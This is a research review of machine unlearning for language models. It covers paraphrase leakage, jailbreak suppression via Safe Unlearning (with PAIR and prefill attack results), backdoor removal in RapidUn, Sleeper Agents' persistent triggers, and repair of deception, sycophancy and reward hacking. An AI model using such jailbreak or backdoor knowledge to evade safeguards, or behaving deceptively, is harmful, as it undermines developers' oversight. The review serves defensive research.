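On the small model, NPO's forgetting score equals retraining's, even though NPO's answers stay much closer in meaning to the forgotten ones. This supports Li and colleagues' complaint that the usual scores miss paraphrases, and it means those scores can't measure how much the new methods help with paraphrases. When the largest model had to forget 1%, every method fell well short of retraining.

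The new answers can be false or incoherent. For a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language, the BS-T model generated the fluent but made-up answer that she writes in "the Taiwanese dialect". The BS-S model generated a long sentence that ends in nonsense. Neither answer contains the fact, but a developer might prefer a model that outputs "I don't know".

### Recovering suppressed answers in newer models

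Suppression can also fail when the question is reworded. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested six unlearning methods on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. To find which words an answer depends on, they removed each word of the question in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. On questions about news articles, the words that mattered before unlearning still mattered in 69.6% of the cases where the model kept the right answer, but in only 35.4% of the cases where it lost the right answer.

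They then added a short instruction telling the model to focus on the original key words. On average, this recovered 51.2% of the answers about news and 30.7% of those about the Harry Potter books. For the news articles, it recovered 73.1% after NPO with ordinary training on retained text, and 9.5% after RMU. The search tries many combinations of key words, so some of the recovered answers may be lucky guesses. The researchers attribute the collapse of general ability to losses that penalise every token in an unwanted text, including common words that the model needs everywhere.

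*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tests whether unlearning methods target the weights that store the suppressed facts. The researchers inserted personal details of 1,200 invented people into models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. As in gradient routing, they controlled which weights each example could update, so they knew where the details were stored. Current unlearning methods did well when judged by the models' outputs, but they were poor at targeting the right weights, and attacks could recover the details. A simple gradient-based method erased the details much more robustly when the researchers gave it the correct weights, but developers of ordinary models don't know which weights those are.

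### From some harmful answers to others

*From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that the effects of unlearning could spread widely beyond the training examples. The researchers wanted to protect models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a model trained to refuse. They randomly split the 200 basic harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test, into 100 for unlearning and 100 for testing. For each request in the unlearning set, a model without safety training wrote a harmful answer and GPT-4o wrote a refusal. The researchers also used 1,000 harmless conversations as retain examples. The training included no jailbreaks.

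The paper's method, Safe Unlearning, combines an NPO-type loss on the harmful answers, ordinary training on the refusals, and a retain term. A comparison method trains only on the refusals and harmless conversations. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the 100 unseen requests, with Llama-3.1-8B first and Mistral-7B second. The last column gives the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that each model refused.

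| Training | Ten handwritten jailbreaks | Automated rewriting (PAIR) | Attacker writes the opening | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations only | 67.8 / 74.2 | 80 / 73 | 87 / 92 | 4.0 / 2.8 |
| Refusals | 54.3 / 27.3 | 69 / 65 | 88 / 85 | 4.4 / 5.6 |
| RMU | 0.5 / 14.6 | 9 / 52 | 0 / 3 | 11.6 / 2.0 |
| Circuit Breaker | 3.9 / 7.4 | 7 / 19 | 0 / 0 | 5.2 / 10.0 |
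| Safe Unlearning | 0.8 / 1.7 | 15 / 26 | 0 / 0 | 29.6 / 7.2 |

Safe Unlearning's generalisation gap was very small on the handwritten jailbreaks. On Llama, these jailbreaks succeeded in 0.1% of attempts with the known requests and 0.8% with the unseen ones. On Mistral, the rates were 1.5% and 1.7%. The gap was larger against PAIR, which keeps rewriting its prompt until it works. On Mistral, PAIR succeeded on 17% of the known requests and 26% of the unseen ones.

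Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on three newer Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Safe Unlearning reduced the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks from between 42.7% and 45.5% to 0.6% or less. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. These runs extend the result to another family of models and to larger sizes, though the same researchers carried them out.

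The paper's title suggests more than the experiment tested. The researchers divided one benchmark at random, so both halves probably contain most of its kinds of harm. The known set was therefore a small but fairly representative sample, like the random samples of poisoned images in the benchmark by Goel and colleagues. The researchers did not test whether training a model on one kind of harm, such as theft, changes its answers about another, such as bombs.

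Safe Unlearning showed clearer limits in a test on 240 questions from another benchmark, covering 16 categories of risk. An automated attack on the treated Llama model still often succeeded in categories such as discrimination, hate, privacy and sexual content. Some of these harms are implicit, such as a biased result from a request to sort people by nationality, and others depend on context or policy. PAIR's successes on HarmBench often involved open-ended requests, such as one for an article claiming that the death toll of a genocide was exaggerated. Two articles written for that request can use entirely different arguments, whereas two sets of bomb-making instructions share many steps.

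### Is it only a rise in refusals?

The model might simply have learned to refuse anything that sounds dangerous, which probably explains part of the result on Llama. Safe Unlearning raised Llama's refusals of harmless questions from 4.0% to 29.6%, a serious loss of utility. A comparison of two versions of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the refusal over the harmful answer, also supports this explanation. With a weak version on Llama, 24.1% of the handwritten jailbreaks on unseen requests succeeded, and the model refused 8.8% of harmless questions. With a strong version, only 0.2% of the jailbreaks succeeded, but the model refused 35.6% of harmless questions.

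But refusals can't be the whole explanation. On Llama, Circuit Breaker cut the success of handwritten jailbreaks from 67.8% to 3.9%, while refusals of harmless questions rose only from 4.0% to 5.2%. On Mistral, RMU cut jailbreak success from 74.2% to 14.6%, while refusals of harmless questions fell slightly. Training the model only to refuse the same 100 requests did much less against jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to jailbreaks changing the model's internal representation of a request, so that it no longer resembles the requests the model learned to refuse, whereas the harmful answer stays much the same whatever the prompt.

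The results for attacks that supply the opening of the answer support this explanation. A model that has only learned to begin with a refusal tends to continue when given a helpful first line. The refusal-trained Llama did so for 88% of unseen requests, while Llama did so for none after Safe Unlearning. Safe Unlearning also made individual steps within harmful answers less likely. In an unseen answer about hiring a killer, the probability of the word "criminal" at one point fell from 0.51 to 0.00004.

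Zhang and colleagues also tested Safe Unlearning without its refusal loss. Both models then responded to harmful questions with meaningless repetition, so the suppression did not depend on teaching them to refuse. The researchers also wrote 100 harmless questions on related subjects, such as how a city's water supply works. After Safe Unlearning, Llama gave useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. The models had therefore kept much of the underlying knowledge and had mainly lost the ability to use it in harmful answers.

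### Why one spreads and the other escapes

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Li and colleagues examined other answers to the same question, while Zhang and colleagues examined answers to different questions. When training suppresses an answer, its probability shifts to other outputs, often to paraphrases of that answer. Safe Unlearning trains the model to refuse the same question, so the probability can shift to a refusal instead. RMU and Circuit Breaker disrupt the internal states the model would need to produce any fluent answer, including a paraphrase. NPO alone neither trains the model to refuse nor disrupts these states.

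Whether suppressing known answers also suppresses answers to other questions depends on what the answers have in common inside the model. Zhang and colleagues plotted the model's internal states for harmful and harmless answers and found that they formed separate clusters. Two-dimensional plots can exaggerate such separation, but the word probabilities also suggest that harmful answers share a feature. Even the common opening "Here are some" became extremely unlikely before a harmful answer, while the word "Here" kept a probability of 0.93 in reply to a question about business etiquette in Japan. Harmful answers also share phrases. For example, an instruction to use a fake identity document appeared both in a known answer about buying a gun and in an unseen one about airport security.

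The retain examples probably matter too. Harmless conversations contain no harmful answers, so training on them doesn't penalize the model for suppressing all harmful answers together. In TOFU, the remaining data contain many similar questions about other authors, which the model has to keep answering. Suppressing every fact about any author would violate the retain term, so the model is more likely to change only the particular sentences it was trained against.

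This explanation combines two studies that used different models, losses and measures of success. A direct test would suppress facts about invented authors while training the model to say that it doesn't know, then count how often it still states those facts in other words. If paraphrases became rare, the lack of a replacement answer would be the main cause. If they persisted, the more likely cause would be that the answers share too little for the suppression to spread.

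## Removing backdoors and trained misconduct from language models

Researchers who plant a backdoor in a language model know which training examples caused it, whereas nobody knew which training text had caused the harmful answers in the earlier tests. They can therefore give an unlearning method a few of the poisoned examples and test it on prompts it never received. *RapidUn* (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025) did this with about 40 of 799 poisoned examples, a discovery rate of 5%, and cut the backdoor's success rate from 84.4% to 15.3%.

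### The RapidUn backdoor test

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Dolly-15k, a collection of instructions with written answers, using 7,192 clean examples and 799 poisoned ones. Each poisoned example had a trigger at the start or end of the instruction and an off-topic science fiction answer, such as a claim that people can obtain Bitcoin only by telepathy.

The triggers belong to three families: small changes to characters, unusual formatting or symbols, and reworded expressions. Each family has several variants, and the researchers withheld some variants from training. New prompts with the training triggers test whether removal reaches the roughly 760 undiscovered examples, which contain the same triggers. New prompts with the withheld variants are a harder test, because those variants appear in none of the training examples, known or undiscovered. The poisoned model gave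 science-fiction answers to 46.2% of these prompts, so it had learned something broader than the exact triggers.

RapidUn receives 120 clean examples in addition to the 40 poisoned ones. Unlike the retain sets in most of the image experiments, this clean set contains no undiscovered bad examples. A developer could get such a set by checking 120 examples by hand, which is far easier than finding all 799 bad ones. RapidUn keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains only small added matrices called LoRA adapters.

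### How influence sets the weights

RapidUn combines gradient ascent on the known bad examples with ordinary training on the clean ones. It minimises

L = average over clean examples of w(x) · ℓ(x) − c · average over known bad examples of w(x) · ℓ(x)

where ℓ(x) is the model's loss on the answer in example x, w(x) is the weight of that example, and c sets the strength of forgetting. If every weight is 1, this is gradient ascent with a retain term. RapidUn instead calculates the weights before training, from estimates of how much the examples influence one another.

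1. Estimate the influence of each of the 160 examples on every example in both sets. An estimator called RapidIn makes this affordable for a large language model.
2. Score each known bad example by its average influence on the known bad examples, minus its average influence on the clean ones.
3. Score each clean example by its average influence on the clean examples, minus its average influence on the bad ones.
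4. Within each set, measure how far each score lies from the median, in units of the typical spread.
5. Convert these distances into positive weights, limit them to between 0.2 and 3, and rescale them to average 1.

A bad example therefore gets a high weight if it affects the other bad examples strongly and the clean ones only a little. With the published settings, a bad example scoring one unit above the median gets about 12 times the weight of one scoring one unit below. For the backdoor tests, Zhao and colleagues add extra terms to the scores, computed from the poisoned answers alone.

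The table gives the main results. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. LoReUn is an earlier method that weights each bad example by its loss.

| Method | Attack success, training triggers | Attack success, withheld variants | Perplexity on clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 84.4% | 46.2% | 50.5 |
| Training on the 120 clean examples only | 86.0% | 47.2% | 54.6 |
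| Gradient ascent | 25.3% | 13.2% | 45.3 |
| LoReUn | 21.4% | 12.5% | 44.9 |
| RapidUn | 15.3% | 9.6% | 44.6 |
| Retraining without any poison | 5.0% | 4.5% | 30.6 |

Training on clean examples alone left the backdoor in place, as fine-tuning usually did in the image classifiers. RapidUn closed about 87% of the gap between the poisoned and retrained models on the training triggers and about 88% on the withheld variants. Removal therefore worked about as well on new trigger variants as on new prompts with familiar triggers.

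Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained words typical of the science-fiction responses. This test would miss other kinds of nonsense, so they also had a language model judge whether the answers were still off-topic or contaminated. RapidUn's rates on this second test were 15.3% and 9.9%, almost the same as on the first.

### Ten, 20, 40 and 80 known examples

The researchers then varied the number of known bad examples while keeping 120 clean ones. Each cell shows attack success on the training triggers, then on the withheld variants, both averaged over three runs.

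| Known bad examples | Discovery rate α | Gradient ascent | LoReUn | RapidUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | 39% / 20% | 31% / 19% | 24% / 15% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 31% / 18% | 26% / 16% | 19% / 12% |
| 40 | 5% | 25% / 13% | 21% / 12% | 15% / 9.7% |
| 80 | 10% | 19% / 10% | 17% / 9.5% | 13% / 7.8% |

Ten examples were enough for RapidUn to remove most of the backdoor. On the training triggers, it did as well with 20 examples as gradient ascent did with 80. Results varied most between runs with ten examples, by 4 points for RapidUn and 8 for LoReUn. Each run made two passes through its data, so runs with more known examples probably also trained for more steps. The table may therefore overstate the benefit of the extra examples.

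The influence estimates explain only a small part of RapidUn's advantage. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the influence scores with each example's loss and kept the rest of the procedure, attack success on the training triggers was 16.8%, compared with 15.4% for influence and 25.8% for random scores. LoReUn also uses the loss, but it left attack success at 21.4%. The way RapidUn turns scores into weights, for both clean and bad examples, therefore seems to matter more than the compute-intensive influence estimates.

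RapidUn did less well in other settings. On Mistral-7B, it lowered attack success on the training triggers from 62.5% to 22.4%, while retraining lowered it to 3.0%. The result was much worse for Llama-3-8B trained on Alpaca-57k, a larger collection of instructions. Retraining lowered attack success by 96.7 percentage points, so the poisoned model must have started at 96.7% or more. RapidUn lowered it by only 29.0 points, so at least two thirds of the attacks still worked and a developer could not treat the backdoor as removed. Zhao and colleagues call this suppression "competitive" and stress that RapidUn ran 77 times faster than retraining. It also beat gradient ascent (9.0 points) and LoReUn (16.0 points).

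### When the known examples lack the trigger

A backdoor can also survive training that appears to have removed the misconduct. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt, then put them through standard safety training. In one test, they trained a model not to misbehave on prompts that had provoked the misconduct without the trigger. The model stopped misbehaving on such prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

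RapidUn's later results don't contradict this, because its known examples contain triggers. Gradient ascent on those examples directly weakens the link between the triggers and the unwanted answers. Training on prompts without the trigger doesn't test that link, so the model can behave well on all of them and still retain the link. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the few known examples include the feature that activates the behaviour. Even that may not be enough, because the RapidUn tests cover only close variants. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that the removal would withstand paraphrased or indirect requests, or attempts to recover the behaviour over several turns of conversation.

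### Subtracting a behaviour from the weights

Gradient ascent trains the model away from the known examples. Weight subtraction starts by doing the opposite. The developer trains a copy of the model to show more of the behaviour, measures how its weights changed, and moves the original model's weights the other way:

τ = θ_tuned − θ

θ_new = θ − λτ

Here θ is the original model's weights, θ_tuned is the copy's weights, and λ sets the step size. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* and named τ a task vector. They chose λ using validation data.

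In one test, they tried to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They fine-tuned a copy on highly toxic online comments, subtracted the resulting vector, and had a classifier rate 1,000 outputs from each model. The last column shows perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| After subtraction | 0.8% | 16.9 |
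| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Random change of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

The researchers didn't have to find the text that had made GPT-2 toxic, because other toxic comments served as a sample of the behaviour. Subtraction also avoided the collapse that gradient ascent caused. Fine-tuning the copy lowers its loss, so the training has a natural end point, which gradient ascent lacks. The developer then decides how far to move in the opposite direction.

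Subtraction also worked on image models. Ilharco and colleagues applied it to eight classification tasks separately. In the largest model, average accuracy on the task to be forgotten fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general test, dropped only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

With only a handful of examples, the copy would learn their topics, phrasing and format along with the behaviour, and the developer would subtract those too. A similar problem arises even with larger datasets. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction could not make Llama-2-7B much less toxic without harming its reasoning and general knowledge. The paper instead compares the toxic vector with vectors from seven unrelated fine-tuned models, including ones trained on physics books and novels. Removing what they share leaves a component specific to toxicity, and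 subtracting only that component reduced toxicity with little harm to the control tasks.

A contrastive version removes the shared part more directly. The developer fine-tunes one copy on the behaviour and another on its opposite, then subtracts the difference between them:

θ_new = θ − λ(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (Fierro and Roger, 2025) proposes training two copies of a model on opposite behaviours and using the difference between their weights to adjust the original model. To reduce sycophancy, for instance, a developer could train one copy on flattering answers and the other on candid answers to the same questions. Both copies learn the topics and the format, so these largely cancel out when one copy's weights are subtracted from the other's. Fierro and Roger report that the effect often extended further beyond the training distribution than the effect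 of steering the model's internal activations.

Toxicity and sycophancy are broad tendencies, so these results are weak evidence about hidden triggers. In principle, the contrastive version suits triggers well. A developer with 15 poisoned examples could train one copy of the model on the poisoned answers and another on correct answers to the same prompts, and the copies should then differ mainly in their response to the trigger. But the original model already gives the poisoned answers, so training the first copy on them would barely move its weights in the direction that produces the backdoor behaviour.

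### Restoring facts that bad data overwrote

A backdoored model still gives its ordinary answers when the trigger is absent. False training documents can instead replace correct answers that the model used to give. Repairing the model then requires restoring those answers, and the developer may not have a list of them.

In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning can do this. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, such as their places of birth, and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing false versions. Further training on these passages made Llama-3 8B less accurate on questions about the facts, and the drop was larger when the passages also contained more unrelated, correct material. Accuracy fell from 65.8% to 61.5% with no such material, and to 45.7% when each passage also had four correct facts about other subjects.

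Rezaei and colleagues then gave the unlearning methods the false passages but none of the correct facts. With the four-fact passages, NPO raised accuracy to 63.4%, while gradient ascent lowered it to 35.3%. NPO recovered 73.4% of the facts the model had lost, and gradient ascent recovered 21.3%. Gradient ascent was good at removing the false answers, but in 66.3% of cases the model replaced them with other wrong ones.

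The correct facts must still have been in the model, since they weren't in the unlearning data. Suppressing one answer raises the probability of other likely ones, which probably explains both NPO's success here and its failure with paraphrases. For a famous person, the next most likely answer was often the truth the model had learned earlier. Facts of a kind the original model knew well, such as citizenship, came back more often than awards or causes of death.

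Recovery failed for a less regular kind of damage. Rezaei and colleagues took Wikipedia passages and replaced common names with those of five famous people, changing "John" to "Nelson Mandela", for example. Accuracy on questions about the five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method raised it above 32.4%. The passages attach many unrelated claims to each person, so there is no single false answer to suppress.

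The main experiments used every false passage for unlearning, so α was 1. In a variation closer to the few-shot case, the researchers corrupted the model with the longer passages but unlearned with a separate set containing only the false statements. NPO still reached 60.5% on the four-fact version, so it did not need the original documents. Training on the false passages had also lowered accuracy on similar facts about people the passages never targeted. This suggests that much of the damage is shared across facts and that suppressing a few false facts might repair others, but the experiment doesn't show this because the separate set covered the same false facts.

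### Subtracting from an earlier version of the model

A later paper from largely the same team applies weight subtraction to this problem. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, avoid fine-tuning a model that already knows the bad data. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. The method, Model State Arithmetic (MSA), takes a checkpoint from before the bad data, fine-tunes it on the known set, and subtracts the resulting change from the final model:

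θ_new = θ_final − λ(θ_early,tuned − θ_early)

The early checkpoint hasn't learned the behaviour yet, so the change in its weights shows more clearly what the bad data did. The developer can't simply use the early checkpoint, because it lacks everything the model learned afterwards.

The table gives accuracy on the RESTOR questions. For MSA, it shows the version that starts from the last checkpoint before the false documents.

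| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 44.31% | 37.60% |
| Ordinary task-vector subtraction | 44.50% | 38.47% |
| NPO | 48.45% | 34.73% |
| MSA | 63.95% | 47.80% |
| Never corrupted | 64.80% | 49.76% |

Ordinary subtraction had almost no effect, while MSA recovered 96% of the lost accuracy on Llama and 84% on OLMo. MSA also worked with an older checkpoint. OLMo had trained on about 4 trillion tokens before the false documents, and a checkpoint from 500 billion tokens still gave 45.67%. A checkpoint that early worked less well on TOFU's invented authors. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that this is because misinformation leaves a more distinctive change in the weights.

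NPO did much worse here than in the 2024 tests. In those tests, the corruption and the repair changed only the same small set of added weights, which may have made the corruption unusually easy to undo.

MSA also received all the false documents, so these results don't show how well it would work with only a few of them. If the known examples share a trigger, a small sample might produce nearly the same change in the weights as the full set. The developer would also need a checkpoint saved before the bad data entered training, but a developer who has found 15 of 500 poisoned examples may not know when the other 485 were introduced.

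### Misconduct on unfamiliar tests

Many kinds of misconduct have no trigger and come from ordinary training. A developer can observe them on some prompts but needs to remove them on all prompts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, tested how far such repairs generalize. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks and reward hacking, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

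For each failure, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names and scores but never saw the test questions. The researchers kept another benchmark entirely hidden. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions planted in the material it processes, the visible benchmarks used plain text, while the hidden one tested an agent using tools. For hallucination, the hidden benchmark used a different dataset.

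The method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks also beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then tested the models with Petri, an automated auditor that generates new scenarios and holds conversations of up to five turns. The treated models behaved better than the untreated ones for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

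The improvement generalised only when the agents optimised a variety of benchmarks rather than just one. The three visible jailbreak benchmarks, for example, used an adversarial string of characters, a role-play persona and a reworded request, so a method that blocked only one of these would have scored poorly overall.

The repairs lowered scores on an instruction-following test for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The study's safeguard allowed these drops because it could reliably detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points.

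Chen and colleagues chose each hidden benchmark to test the same mechanism as the visible ones. They treat lying under pressure and lying when told to as different cases, and a repair for one need not fix the other. The results therefore show that removal of a known failure can extend to new prompts and formats, but not that repairing one failure removes another. The agents could also generate plenty of training data, mostly from the model's own outputs, so the study provides little evidence about how few examples would be enough.

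A newly discovered failure would have no existing benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of the failure into a realistic test. Agents could then try to improve a model's score on that test. The test would be limited by its examples. If none of them contained a backdoor's trigger, a model could pass the whole test with the backdoor intact.

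## How many examples are needed, and which

RapidUn removed most of a language-model backdoor with ten known examples, about 1% of the total. Retraining failed against a trigger in images even when the developer knew 80% of the poisoned examples. The number of examples needed therefore depends heavily on the method, but also on how the known examples relate to the rest and on what the training data still contain. Statistical theory covers part of this question, namely how much unwanted data can stay in a training set before a model learns from it.

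### Moving the data away from an unwanted distribution

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, describe the problem with three probability distributions. The unwanted data come from p₁, the data to keep come from p₂, and p is the distribution of the training data after some deletions. They compare distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = average over x drawn from q of log(q(x) / p(x))

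The divergence is zero when q and p are the same, and grows as p gives less probability to the things that q produces. A successful deletion satisfies two conditions:

KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ ρ (removal) and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε (preservation)

Suppose p₁ and p₂ are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 and 2. For two such curves, the divergence is half the squared distance between the centres, so K = KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = 2. If the edited data match p₂ exactly, removal is 2 and the damage ε is zero. More removal than that means overshooting p₂. For bell curves of equal width, Allouah and colleagues prove that the smallest possible damage is

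ε = (√ρ − √K)², for ρ ≥ K

A removal of 3 therefore costs (√3 − √2)², or about 0.10, and puts the centre of the edited data at about 2.45.

Their main theorems concern how many samples must go. Let n₂ be the number of wanted samples and m the number of unwanted samples left after random deletion. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bell curve that best fits the remaining data satisfies

ρ ≥ (1/2 − 3(m/n₂)²) · K − e/2

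ε ≤ 3(m/n₂)² · K + e

where e = (3 ln(4/δ) / n₂) · (1 + m/n₂) allows for sampling error. In words, the damage shrinks with the square of the ratio of unwanted samples left to wanted samples. The table works this out for the two curves above, with 1,000 samples from each and δ = 0.05. The middle columns give the expected result, and the last two give what the theorem guarantees.

| Unwanted samples left | Centre of edited data | Removal | Damage | Guaranteed removal | Damage limit |
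|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none | 6.03 |
| 500 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.22 | none | 1.52 |
| 200 | 1.67 | 1.39 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The guarantee is loose but qualitatively correct. Deleting half the unwanted samples still leaves the centre a third of the way back towards p₁.

Selective deletion does better than random deletion by removing the unwanted samples furthest from the average of the wanted ones. The unwanted samples that remain look much like wanted data, so they distort the fit less. When the wanted and unwanted distributions overlap heavily and a fraction u of the unwanted samples remains, the damage is roughly proportional to u⁴, compared with u² for random deletion. If half of them remain, the damage is a sixteenth of what it was before deletion, instead of a quarter,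 ignoring constants.

### Why the theory is too hopeful about triggers

If 100 poisoned images remain among 49,500 clean ones, m/n₂ is 0.002 and the formula predicts almost no remaining effect, but Goel and colleagues found that the backdoor survives in this case. A bell curve has only one centre, so the wanted samples outweigh the unwanted ones, whereas a classifier can learn one rule for ordinary images and another for images with white pixels.

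A second result by Allouah and colleagues shows where the guarantee gives out. For a model that fits the edited data as well as possible,

extra loss on unwanted data ≥ ρ − KL(p₁,ₓ ‖ pₓ)

where the subscript x means that the divergence compares only the inputs and ignores their labels. Images with white pixels make up 0.2% of the remaining data, which puts the poison at a large divergence of about 6.2. But all of that comes from the inputs being rare. The remaining poisoned images still have the label "airplane", so the right-hand side is zero and the theorem promises nothing. With swapped cat and dog labels, the inputs are common, so the theorem does promise something, in line with retraining's steady improvement on that task.

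### Choosing what to delete in real data

Allouah and colleagues also tested selective deletion on text and photographs. The table gives the share of the unwanted data they had to delete, before retraining, to halve the model's recall or accuracy on that data. For the bell curves, it gives the share needed to reach half of the maximum removal.

| Data | Unwanted part | Random deletion | Selective deletion |
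|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves, close together | one curve | 65% | 18% |
| Bell curves, far apart | one curve | 65% | 50% |
| Online comments | comments with certain swear words | 100% | 85% |
| Text messages | spam | 90% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | cats | 80% | 50% |

The selective column uses whichever of several scoring rules did best on each dataset, which makes the approach look somewhat better than it is. Even so, on real data it had to delete at least half of the unwanted examples.

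Other unlearning methods needed similar shares of the examples. To bring accuracy on cats down to 20%, retraining needed 60% of the cats with selective deletion and 80% with random deletion. SalUn, a gradient-based method, needed 55% and 68%. It needed 75% when given the most typical cats, so choosing those was no better than choosing at random.

Allouah and colleagues state that selective deletion starts from a complete list of unwanted examples. A developer who has found only 15 of 500 crossed sevens cannot rank the other 485. The result can still guide the search, since it suggests looking first for bad examples that least resemble ordinary data. In *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, Pandey and Kulkarni (2026) extend the theory beyond bell curves by treating removal as a hypothesis test, and prove rules for combining several unwanted domains. Removing several domains is closer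 to removing a behaviour with several distinct parts, but someone must still specify the domains first.

### Five percent of the forget set

Results from language-model experiments are much more encouraging. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a benchmark's forget set an unlearning method uses. A coreset is a small subset that works about as well as the full set.

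The experiments used two benchmarks, WMDP and MUSE. WMDP provides articles on biosecurity and cybersecurity, then tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. In MUSE, a model has to forget the Harry Potter books or a collection of news articles. The unlearning methods were NPO and RMU. RMU scrambles a model's internal states on unwanted text. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP questions for Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

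| Share of the forget set | Biosecurity, RMU | Biosecurity, NPO | Cybersecurity, RMU | Cybersecurity, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64.7% | 64.7% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| 5%, random | 28.0% | 27.5% | 26.7% | 32.8% |
| 10%, random | 27.6% | 25.5% | 26.0% | 31.8% |
| 100% | 30.5% | 25.9% | 26.4% | 31.8% |

Unlearning with 5% of the examples reduced general knowledge, measured by the MMLU test, about as much as unlearning with all of them, and sometimes less. On WMDP, RMU worked with as little as 1% of the examples. The MUSE results followed the same pattern.

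RMU needed more passes over smaller subsets. It normally goes through the whole biosecurity set once, but with 1% of the set it needed more than 70 passes to match that result, so it processed roughly as much text in total.

Choosing examples carefully added little over choosing them at random. Pal and colleagues compared random subsets with subsets chosen by gradient size, by distance from the centre of a cluster, or by how well the model had memorised each text. Most differences were within the spread between random subsets. One exception was NPO on biosecurity with 5% of the articles, where choosing by gradient size improved both forgetting and general knowledge by more than that spread.

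### Efficient methods or easy benchmarks?

Pal and colleagues lean towards the explanation that the benchmarks are easy, and their keyword experiment supports it. They had another language model pick out the words in each subset most relevant to the subject, then ran RMU on those words alone for 300 passes. This had most of the effect of training on the whole subset. If a list of biological terms is enough, the model has probably learned to break down when such terms appear. Given a passage about bacteria in urine samples, the treated models continued with nonsense. On WMDP, any question a model can no longer answer correctly counts as success, so the benchmark cannot distinguish a model that never learned the subject from one that fails whenever the vocabulary comes up.

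Pal and colleagues also suspect that the articles overlap heavily, and they expect the effect to be weaker for unrelated examples, such as random label errors.

Unlearning with the small subsets was more than superficial. An automated attack raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions by 20.7 points after unlearning with 5% of the examples, and by 21.8 points after unlearning with the full set. But further training on unrelated material, such as school mathematics problems, restored the lost answers faster in some of the models that had unlearned from a subset than in those that had used the full set. A larger set may therefore make removal last longer, even when it doesn't change the results of the first test.

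### Why retraining needs so many more

Retraining leaves out the known examples and trains on the rest of the data, including every bad example that nobody found. RMU and NPO train directly against the known examples and do not use the other 95% of the WMDP articles. Their retain text comes from unrelated subjects, so it does not teach the model the unwanted material again.

The biosecurity experiment would match the poisoned-image experiment more closely if the unused articles were in the retain set. The method would then have to suppress some biosecurity articles while preserving others much like them. The cat experiment is close to this setup. SalUn also acts against the chosen examples, but it needed more than half of the cats, presumably because the other cats stayed in the retained data with their usual label.

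The percentages also measure different things. A benchmark's forget set is itself a sample of what the model may have read on the subject, so 5% of that set is not the same as a discovery rate of 0.05. The usual RMU recipe for WMDP uses only the first 600 of about 25,000 collected articles.

### Finding the text behind a song

A real request may name a behaviour without supplying any examples. A music publisher might ask a company to stop its model reciting a song, and the company must then decide which text to unlearn. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) calls this step forget set curation and introduces a benchmark for it, CleanSlate, with 4,616 hit songs and 50 books.

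The training text behind a song is hard to list. Five-word sequences found in one training corpus cover 94.2% of "Never Gonna Give You Up", and the matches come from at least 147 documents. Copies and quotations of the lyrics appear in places such as a code file and a restaurant review. Some matching text is older than the song. A song by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, so a corpus collected before the song's release already contained part of its lyrics.

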